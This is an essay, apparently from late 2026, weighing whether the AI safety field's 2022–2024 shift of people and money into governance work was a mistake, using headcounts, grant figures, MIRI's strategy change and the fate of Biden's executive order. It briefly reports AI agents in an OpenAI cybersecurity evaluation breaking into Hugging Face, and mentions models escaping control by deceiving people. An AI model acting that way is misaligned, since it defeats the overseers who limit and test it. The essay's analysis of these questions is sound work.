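# Did the Political Reversal Show That AI Safety's Bet on Governance Was a Mistake?

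## What the governance bet was and how politics turned against it

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the AI safety field is the researchers, advocates, funders and organisations that work mainly towards that end. Between 2022 and 2024 the field put a large share of its new people and money into influencing governments, through policy research, advocacy, drafting laws and jobs in public service. This was the governance bet. From the second half of 2024 to the end of 2025, governments, above all the American one, dropped much of their support for AI safety. People in the field have argued ever since about whether this political reversal showed that the bet was a mistake.

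In April 2026 a researcher who had helped design the 2024 strategy published a series of posts, *Have we already lost?*, that counted many of the governance plans as failures. In the US midterm elections that November, candidates who wanted stricter oversight of AI won important races for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* lists the architects of two sweeping state AI laws among the winners, though most of the candidates backed by the rival, industry-funded group also won. The bet probably looked like a failure in April, but by November that was harder to say, and it was not obvious how much of the change the field could take credit for.

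### Technical research and governance work

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives a good idea of what "catastrophic harm" means here. Biden singled out AI models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people.

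The AI safety field works mainly on catastrophic risks, but politicians often use "AI safety" more loosely. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the phrase sometimes covers misinformation, diversity policy and climate change, and that some Republicans regard it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Biden's order encouraged the confusion by addressing discrimination and workers' rights alongside weapons.

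Technical research is work on making AI systems safe or measuring their dangers. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its outputs. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

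Governance work tries to influence the people and institutions that decide how companies develop AI. Its typical products include bills such as California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made developers of large models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and government testing institutes. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States launched a counterpart in November 2023, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

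Technical and governance work overlap most in evaluations. A government cannot sensibly restrict dangerous models unless somebody can test for danger, so the technical work of building a test may matter chiefly because it makes a rule possible. The 2024 strategy relied on such tests and centred on responsible scaling policies, in which companies publicly promised to stop or slow down if tests showed that their models had become too dangerous. *Have we already lost?* was written by one of the researchers who first proposed these policies, with the idea that companies would "gate scaling on concrete evaluations".

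That researcher remembers the plan as having roughly three stages. The field would first buy time, mainly through voluntary company commitments and agreed red lines. It would then get useful research out of AI systems that were powerful but not yet too dangerous, and finally turn that research into technical and political solutions. One reader objected that this was the plan of the circle around Constellation, a research hub in Berkeley, and that other parts of the field had other plans. The objection seems fair, and it is a reason not to treat the field as having made a single choice.

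Still, the plan helps explain why so many technically minded people supported governance work. They wanted to give technical research time to succeed. If governance and technical research complement each other in this way, moving a person from one to the other also changes how useful everyone else's work is, which a simple comparison of the two will miss.

Much of this was an insider strategy, in which the field sought influence mostly through officials, experts and companies rather than voters. Company commitments and testing institutes need only a few well-placed people to agree, and they can disappear when those people leave or change their minds.

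### Timelines and policy windows

Arguments for the bet relied heavily on two ideas. One was "timelines," the field's word for beliefs about how soon AI will be able to do most human intellectual work. Someone with short timelines expects this within a few years. By April 2026, according to *Have we already lost?*, nobody could rule out that programming would be almost fully automated by 2028.

Short timelines favour whatever produces results quickly, which could be an emergency rule or a monitoring technique that a company can adopt next month. They can make governance work more urgent, since a law that arrives in 2035 would come too late if dangerous systems arrive in 2028. But they count against some of it, because a young official may need ten years to reach a position of influence, and a new agency needs time to hire people and earn trust.

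Kraus describes a policy window that opened in early 2023, meaning a limited period when officials were willing to act on a problem they usually ignore. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of the chatbot, according to the polling organisation Pew. A prominent open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By late May the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction.

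The case for moving fast at such a moment is that officials can turn proposals they would normally file away into policy within months. The risk is that the window closes before the proposals become lasting policy. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes another vote of the legislature. The field could therefore have achieved a lot while the window was open and still keep little of it. The durable share is the fraction of the value of governance work that remains after the government turns hostile.

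### Chronology

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, the date in HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI.
- 1 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agree a declaration on AI safety, the UK government (2023) announces.
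- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047 and gives his reasons in a letter to the state senate, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
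- February 2025: At the Paris AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance criticises "hand-wringing about safety", a remark quoted in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).
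- April 2026: The AI company Anthropic gives a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with a notable ability to find and exploit software flaws, as described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.
- May 2026: The US Commerce Department announces that Google, xAI and Microsoft will submit models for security testing, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).
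- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order asking developers to share models with advanced hacking abilities with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, reports Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.
- July 2026: AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR.
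- August 2026: The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 29 September 2026: The White House presents an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, reports Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
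- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections, reports Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

### Two meanings of "mistake"

People who call the governance bet a mistake may mean that it turned out badly, in that the same people and money would have done more good elsewhere. Or they may mean that the field chose badly given what it knew or could have found out at the time. A sensible decision can still turn out badly, as when a household buys fire insurance and never has a fire.

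A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can come. Let V be the value of governance work if the government stays friendly, and d the durable share. Let p be the probability of a hostile turn, as a sensible person would have estimated it when making the decision, and T the value of the same effort in technical research. The expected value of governance work is then

(1 − p) × V + p × d × V

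and the bet was sound if that exceeds T. To take invented numbers, suppose that governance work under a friendly government is worth twice as much as technical research (V = 2T), that a hostile turn is as likely as not (p = 0.5), and that 30 per cent of the value would survive it (d = 0.3). The expected value comes to 1.3T, so governance is the better choice. If the hostile turn then happens, the field ends up with 0.6T, which is worse than technical research would have given it. That would be a good decision with a bad result, and no amount of evidence about the result alone would settle whether the decision was reasonable.

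The formula leaves out several things. The durable share could be negative, if advocacy made a hostile government more hostile. Technical research also depends on politics, because companies may not adopt a costly safety technique unless somebody presses them to. And the field was deciding how to divide its effort, so the useful comparison is between what the last people it moved into governance did there and what they would have done in technical research, where some would have made poor engineers.

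The result also depends on when it is assessed. Gold reports that the Trump administration took a more hands-off approach to regulation until Mythos appeared, and Reuters describes the June 2026 order as a shift in the president's strategy. An assessment in late 2026 has to include these changes, which one at the end of 2025 would have missed. But it should not assume that the AI safety field caused them, since Washington was alarmed by a commercial model that could break into computers.

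### What a judgement requires

To decide whether the bet had a bad result, one would have to:

1. Measure what the field put in. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, meaning one person's full-time work for a year.
2. Work out what the reversal destroyed and what survived it, and subtract any damage that the advocacy itself did.
3. Settle attribution, that is, how much of each outcome the field's work caused. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is a good test. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended it by talking about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Catastrophic risk does not come up in her argument, so the field cannot simply claim the vote as its own.
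4. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the same people and money gone into technical research or into a different political strategy. Nobody should assume that technical research would have paid off. *Have we already lost?* also lists the more ambitious technical programmes among the disappointments since 2024.

Judging the decision requires different evidence, and the hard part is avoiding hindsight. It means working out what a well-informed person could have known between 2022 and 2024, and what probability that person should have assigned to politics turning hostile.

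Some of the warning signs were public. A law firm's client alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), describes the revocation as "previewed for several months". Kraus traces part of the change in mood to late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules for general-purpose AI models. But five weeks before that election, Newsom still cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks in his veto message as a sign that serious work was under way. This is weak evidence that the reversal was not yet obvious, since he had a veto to justify, but he evidently did not expect his readers to find the claim absurd.

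The decision to bet on governance was a mistake only if an alternative looked better at the time. Some alternatives were hedges, such as keeping more people in technical research or putting more effort into state laws that a new president could not revoke. If such hedges needed few resources and the field neglected them, the decision looks worse, even if most of the bet was reasonable.

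## How much effort went into governance, and how far short timelines drove it

No one tracked how much effort was going into AI governance at the time. The closest thing to a census is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Stephen McAleese looked up every AI safety organisation he could find and guessed from its staff page and output how many people there worked on the problem full time. He arrived at roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in what he calls non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

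On those figures, governance grew from a quarter of the field to 45 per cent and accounted for 400 of the 700 people the field added. This is probably what most people mean when they say the field bet on governance, but technical researchers were still the majority in 2025.

### Was the shift as large as it looks?

The 2022 figure is shaky. Growth from 100 people working on governance to 500 in three years would be about 70 per cent a year, but the trend McAleese fits to his own data is about 30 per cent a year for non-technical staff and 21 per cent for technical staff. At 30 per cent a year, 500 people in 2025 would mean nearly 230 in 2022, more than twice his original estimate.

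The most likely explanation is that he knew of fewer organisations in 2022. His 2025 lists give founding years, which makes it possible to estimate the 2022 split. The governance list adds up to 489 people, slightly below his rounded total, and 294 of them work at organisations that already existed in 2022. The equivalent technical figure is 386, including three groups that have since closed. By this estimate, governance already made up 43 per cent of the field in 2022, so its share hardly changed between then and 2025.

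McAleese concedes that tracing back has its own flaw. It gives every organisation its 2025 size from the day it began, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. If governance groups grew faster than technical groups after 2022, the method would not show it. The true share in 2022 was probably between 25 and 43 per cent. McAleese also found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This is some independent evidence of real growth, but anybody can adopt the tag, including academics with no interest in catastrophic risk.

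The organisations founded between 2023 and 2025 are a better test of where new effort went, because all their staff are new. They employ 243 technical people and 195 governance people. So governance probably made up a larger share of the field in 2025 than in 2022, by an unknown amount, but governance people were not the majority of newcomers. One reader of McAleese's post thought, based on his graphs, that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even over the last three years.

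### Evaluators, civil servants and company staff

All of these figures depend on how one sorts people whose work is both technical and governance-related, and evaluators are the largest such group. McAleese counts 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research as technical. Both are non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. He also counts 50 people at UK AISI as technical and another 25 there as governance. The 50 testers at UK AISI fit both categories because they do technical research in government.

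The evaluators belong largely with governance if the question is what the field was trying to achieve, because the 2024 plan needed tests mainly to tell companies and governments when to stop. They look more like technical researchers if the question is what else they could have done, because an engineer who builds tests for deception could move to alignment research fairly quickly, unlike a lawyer who drafts bills.

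McAleese's governance list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, and 10 at CAISI. It seems wrong to treat them all as part of the AI safety field's bet on governance, because taxpayers fund their jobs and many of them would be civil servants even if the field didn't exist.

His figures for the safety teams inside AI companies are almost certainly too low. He lists 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, but readers told him that Google DeepMind's team had passed 40. He agreed that he might be underestimating, since he counted only full-time safety teams and many other employees work on safety occasionally. The table below shows how much each choice changes the result.

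| Year and way of counting | Technical | Governance | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, McAleese's original estimate | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, traced back from the 2025 lists | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025, as McAleese sorts people | 604 | 489 | 45% |
| 2025, with METR, Apollo and UK AISI's testers under governance | 504 | 589 | 54% |
| 2025, without UK AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office | 554 | 404 | 42% |
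| 2025, with company teams at twice the size on both sides | 694 | 509 | 42% |
| 2025, with both of the last two changes | 644 | 424 | 40% |

Governance has a majority only if every evaluator is counted as governance staff, and then a slim one. The other adjustments lower its share. Excluding the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute would lower it a little further, since they supply 30 of the governance staff between them and work mostly on AI's present effects on workers and citizens. All these numbers rest on one person's informed guesses about headcounts. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for past years, and inferred that the technical count might still be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

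Headcount is also an imperfect measure of political effort. A dozen lobbyists with good access may matter more than a hundred policy researchers, and senior people may have spent far more of 2023 talking to officials than their job titles suggest.

### Money

The grant records are harder to use than the headcounts, because funders rarely separate technical from governance work in the same way. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which gives away mostly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by its leaders Berger and Oehlsen, sorts its AI grants into "visibility", "safeguards" and "capacity". Visibility covers evaluations, forecasting and public awareness. Safeguards covers both alignment techniques and national policy, and capacity covers training people for either. Each category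 therefore includes both technical research and governance.

The table below gives the main figures and what each one counts. The 2023 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2023 | $30 million | AI safety grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
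| 2023 | about $32 million | McAleese's estimate of what safety teams cost DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture (range $19 million to $54 million) |
| 2024 | about $50 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety research projects |
| 2024 | $168 million | Its grants for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | The same |

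The 2024 research figure comes from Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, and the last three rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The table is not a single series. McAleese puts all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, and $168 million in 2024 alone would be half of that, so the two totals plainly cover different things. Coefficient Giving does not break its totals down further, so it is unclear how much policy work they include.

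According to Berger, the field's largest funder spent roughly $50 million on technical projects in 2024, and about $25 million of that paid for tests of what AI agents can do. The British and American governments were already using some of these tests to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. The funder therefore spent either $50 million or $25 million on technical research that year, depending on whether the tests count, and many people say it should have spent much more.

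Open Philanthropy's governance grants were substantial, though nobody seems to have added them up by year. Its grant register, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, lists $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organisation, for its Technology and Security Policy Center. These three grants alone total over $14 million. The GovAI grant dates from February 2025, so the funding continued after Trump revoked Biden's order.

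Governance funding also began well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's 2020 review, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, describes grants to GovAI and to two Washington think tanks, the Wilson Center and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Part of what looks like a bet made between 2022 and 2024 was the growth of existing institutions.

One large gift doesn't fit into any of these totals. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that later published the open letter calling for a pause, received a cryptocurrency donation that McAleese values at $665 million, nearly twice the total he attributes to Open Philanthropy since 2017. If one counts it as governance money, the field's funding went overwhelmingly to governance before the bet began. But McAleese lists only ten people at the institute, so the size of the gift is a poor measure of how much work the field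 did.

### The 2024 plan and whose plan it was

The three-stage plan for buying time comes from Lawrence Chan's recollection in his April 2026 posts on whether the field had already lost. His list of what the field did to carry it out is less weighted towards government than one might expect. First, the field invested heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do technical research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to have a say in decisions. Second, it steered talented people into evaluations. The last two items were technical work, in which the field developed alignment and control methods that worked on current systems and began work on approaches such as interpretability, to which it could later apply large amounts of AI labour.

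None of these is a campaign for legislation. Chan assumed that nobody could stop AI development in the near future, but that there might be enough political will for promises to pause when things became truly dangerous. He also assumed that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment, so the pause only had to last long enough for AI systems to do much of the alignment work. He said the least effort went into the last stage, turning AI labour into actual solutions, and that many people hoped to improvise that stage.

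Chan himself had moved from alignment research to full-time governance work, according to an undated comment he wrote in his early days as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. He wanted to fund work that would give alignment research more time, and he complained that the fund depended on whoever happened to apply.

The reader who called this "the Constellation Plan" added that Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had put a lot of its work into making other plans possible. The clearest evidence that the reader was right is the strategy that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, adopted in 2023 and set out publicly in January 2024. It contradicted Chan's first assumption. MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans, through an international agreement with real enforcement.

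### From timelines to governance

Both plans are based on the belief that alignment research will not finish in time. A reader replying to MIRI (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum stated the next step in the argument: "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work."

Short timelines favor governance over technical research only if one also thinks alignment is hard. Suppose dangerous AI is nine years away and alignment needs thirty years at the present pace. Even if doubling the number of researchers doubled the speed of research, alignment would still take fifteen years, so only a delay could help. If alignment instead needs twelve years, the same doubling would bring that down to six, and technical research looks like the better use of the extra people.

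The size of the gap also determines what sort of governance is needed. Chan's plan could work with a delay of months, because AI systems would do much of the research, and companies might agree to a delay that short. MIRI's plan needed a delay of decades, which no voluntary commitment could secure. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its then president Nate Soares doubted that people should attempt alignment at all with their current mental abilities, and thought humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

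MIRI is worth following in detail because it gave dates for its reasons. It began an ambitious programme of alignment research in 2017, and by December 2020 Soares had written that the programme had "largely failed". Its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) describes 2021 and 2022 as a time of regrouping, when staff looked for better plans, kept some research going and wrote up their views. They already had short timelines and a very bleak outlook, but they did not turn to policy in those years.

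MIRI gives three reasons for the turn in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic. The public and officials also responded more sensibly to arguments about extinction than they had expected, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Finally, prominent scientists and company heads had begun to say publicly that AI might cause human extinction. To his surprise, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

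Only the first of these reasons has much to do with timelines, and MIRI describes it as a further push for people who already expected AI soon. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the mean was 14.6 years. Nine years was shorter than most people expected at the time, but it leaves room for a good deal of research. Short timelines and despair about alignment were both present in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI changed its strategy only after the public and the Senate also became receptive. GPT-4 arrived in the same year as that shift, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the policy window influenced the change more than timelines did.

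MIRI did not expect to win quickly. The update calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and every other known plan less likely still. If officials were not receptive, MIRI hoped at least to set precedents for them to build on after some future disaster. As a fallback, it also proposed giving governments the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they ever decided to. A plan like that still has value after a hostile political turn if the groundwork survives.

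MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change the organisation's "new top priority". When it introduced its communications strategy in May, MIRI (2024) said it had put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Later that year, one of its communications staff, answering a post by Roko (2024), reported that MIRI had set up a new technical governance team and a communications team, and was doing much less alignment research. The shift involved a tiny share of the field. McAleese removes MIRI from the technical list in 2024 with ten people and adds it to the advocacy list with five. MIRI probably influenced how others thought much more than its size would suggest.

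People objected at the time. Lisa Thiergart, a senior researcher at MIRI, recorded her dissent in the update itself. She thought MIRI could contribute most over the longer run through research, particularly research that regulators could use to set safety standards, and she doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. A commenter on LessWrong argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, which was too few to show that the problem was hopeless, and wanted more people to try independent approaches. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

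The LessWrong objection seems the strongest of these because it concerns the step the argument depends on. If few people had seriously tried to solve alignment, nobody had good grounds for saying it needed thirty years, or ten.

### Governments, funders and jobs

The other big cause was that governments suddenly wanted help. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together spent on AI safety that year. UK AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for 85 of the 195 governance people in McAleese's lists who work at organisations founded after 2022. Much of what looks like a bet on governance was therefore governments hiring, and people could want those jobs without having any view on timelines.

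Funders probably contributed more by neglecting technical research than by favouring governance. Berger wrote in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its technical grants, because it struggled to hire qualified senior staff and was disappointed with the results of past technical spending. A search for an experienced outsider to run the technical programme had failed. He admitted that the organisation had not adjusted quickly enough as better AI systems changed what technical work could achieve. It had not always been confident about governance either. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, who led its governance grantmaking, wondered whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it.

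Slow technical funding may also have left a shortage of technical jobs. MATS, one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers, was by then teaching more than 100 people a year, according to Berger. By McAleese's headline figures, the whole technical field grew by about 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025, and by the traced-back figures only about 70. One programme was therefore training about as many people as the field had new posts. Some trainees surely went back to university or joined company teams that McAleese missed, so the comparison proves little by itself. But it makes it plausible that some people went into governance because it had more openings. If so, technical research lost less from their move than the headcounts imply.

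By 2026 the shortage had reversed, and Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them. The first reason it gives for speeding up its grants is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It had not abandoned governance, and was also hiring for policy work in Washington. But MIRI had taken short timelines as a reason to do less alignment research, while the field's main funder now took them as a reason to fund much more. Berger had explained the difference in 2025, when he wrote that models were becoming capable enough for researchers to test old predictions about dangerous AI and try out remedies.

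## What the reversal undid, and whether advocacy helped provoke it

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. In September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary 308-word pact under which AI companies are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. According to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, the United States was by then further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

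The main argument that the bet failed is that the field spent its years of easy access to officials on an executive order that lasted fifteen months, summits that moved away from safety, and company promises that the companies later loosened. In its strongest form, the argument is also that the effort did harm by helping to create a hostile White House. How much this counts against the bet depends on what the lost policies would have done and whether politics would have turned against AI safety without the advocacy.

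### The executive order

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. His order applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The developer had to tell the government about the training and how it guarded the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

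A company knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so officials could use a threshold of this kind to learn of a powerful model before anybody had tested it. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train good models with less of it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order probably covered no model on the market when Biden signed it, and its value lay in covering the models of the next few years.

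The reporting duty in Biden's executive order gave nobody the power to stop a model. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. Had the duty stood, Anthropic would presumably have been required to give officials its test results for Mythos.

The loss was fairly small in Anthropic's case, because it and OpenAI had already agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. Both companies' relationships with the institute date from the Biden years, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order would have made more difference to companies without such agreements. Google, xAI and Microsoft signed up for security testing only in May 2026, and White House officials then told CAISI to take the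 announcement down. The main practical harm of the revocation was probably that the government had no general right to see those companies' test results for more than fifteen months.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 committed its signatories to very little. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep working on the problem together. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In the speech where he mocked worries about safety, Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

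The reversal was a smaller defeat than it seems, because much of what it undid was symbolic. A useful check on any lost policy is to ask who would have had to act differently the next year if it had survived. For the Bletchley declaration the answer is almost nobody, so losing it was very different from losing the executive order.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 had produced firmer commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish, in time for the Paris summit, the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Paris was therefore the obvious occasion for governments to compare what the companies had published with what they had promised, but governments made little use of it. This was a modest loss, since embarrassment was the only penalty anyone could have imposed.

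Trump's election explains only part of the change. France hosted the summit and set its agenda, and the French government had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models since late 2023. If Harris had won, the Paris summit would probably still have been mostly about investment and access, although her government might have signed the statement.

Lawrence Chan, whose posts describe the 2024 plan, blames the Trump administration for making international cooperation harder by antagonising American allies. In the last main post of *Have we already lost?*, he sees a possible benefit: European governments might now take drastic action against the United States if they became convinced of the danger from AI. A reader asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, and could think of little besides the Netherlands withholding the equipment that Taiwanese chipmakers need.

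### Company promises

The 2024 plan relied more on voluntary commitments than on any law, and those commitments weakened with little involvement from Washington. In the second post of *Have we already lost?*, Chan says that promises to stop when tests find dangerous abilities now seem unlikely to hold. The policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after Anthropic's were much less strict about when a company could continue. Many companies' policies don't mention ending deployment, and he thinks xAI has plausibly already broken its own policy.

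Then Anthropic, which had pioneered these policies, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race no company has such a lead, so if every company followed this rule, none would pause when pausing mattered most.

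This loss passes the test that the Bletchley declaration fails, because under the old promise Anthropic would at some point have had to choose between stopping and visibly breaking its word. Companies still hold models back. Two months after loosening the policy, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model after it appeared too dangerous in testing. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, including to build the next one, so these decisions gain less time than the plan required.

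It is hard to blame the political reversal for this. The threat of regulation gives companies a reason to make promises and keep them, so losing that threat may have hurt. But under any president, a company has an incentive to drop an expensive promise that its rivals have not matched. The change looks more like a failure of the insider strategy, which depended on a few executives continuing to agree.

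### Chan's verdict

Chan judged in April 2026 that "many of our governance and policy plans have failed", and he wrote in the first post of *Have we already lost?* that the failures reflected poorly on how naive he had been two years earlier. As early results came in on election night in 2024, he had thought that AI governance was now on "hard mode". He believes later events proved him right, since the administration opposed or revoked many of the developments he had counted as progress. He still answers no to the question in his title.

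Some readers thought his view was too narrow. He had written that the AI safety field did not really exist independently of Anthropic, which one reader called an exaggeration. Another wondered whether only organisations close to a leading company could still affect events, and a third replied that this was plausible for technical work but seemed false for governance and public opinion. The exchange matters to his verdict because he judges governance mainly by company promises and the federal government, and leaves state legislation out of his list of losses.

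Another reader objected to Chan's description of the administration as "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic". The reader thought such language was ruinous for anyone trying to solve a national problem, because half the voters would conclude that the field hated them. The same reader argued that if Anthropic had publicly taken up evidence of racial bias in leading AI models, it would have won credibility on the right and might have had defenders there when the Pentagon turned on it. Someone else correctly pointed out that Chan had insulted the administration, not its voters, though an official reading the post might not care about the distinction.

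### Would politics have turned anyway?

Trump barely mentioned AI in his campaign, according to Ben Smith (2025) in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* His most serious discussion of it was with the YouTuber Logan Paul, when he worried that deepfakes could start a nuclear war and said that the United States had to take the lead over China. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew when he saw the sums involved. The day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI to announce a $500 billion investment, whereas a big car company might promise $5 billion or $10 billion. If the official is right, Trump would have favoured the industry whatever the AI safety field had done.

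The revocation of Biden's order was also part of a general change of government. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the same document, on subjects from climate change to ethics rules for officials. Causes that depended on these actions lost them, however good or bad their advocates had been. People focused on a single cause can easily make the mistake of reading the revocation as a verdict on AI safety in particular.

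Still, the repeal of the AI order was deliberate. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The complaint about left-wing ideas is the best evidence that the way people advocated for AI safety helped provoke the backlash.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who joined the Trump White House soon afterwards, made this argument early in 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that the Biden administration had polarised the subject by stretching "AI safety" to cover everything from algorithmic bias and misinformation to human extinction. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could blame AI safety policy, and he thinks they were right to. Ball found this ironic, because people who worry about catastrophe mostly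 do not prioritise bias or misinformation. Such people made up most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff, and the institute had published nothing he would call "woke".

Trump's later order against "woke AI" supports his reading. Genevieve Smith (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the order ties the safety and moderation policies of AI models to a "leftist woke agenda". The AI safety field therefore drew part of the hostility because of other people's priorities. It was partly responsible, since it had welcomed an order that combined those priorities with its own, though it could hardly have got its reporting duty from Biden in any other form.

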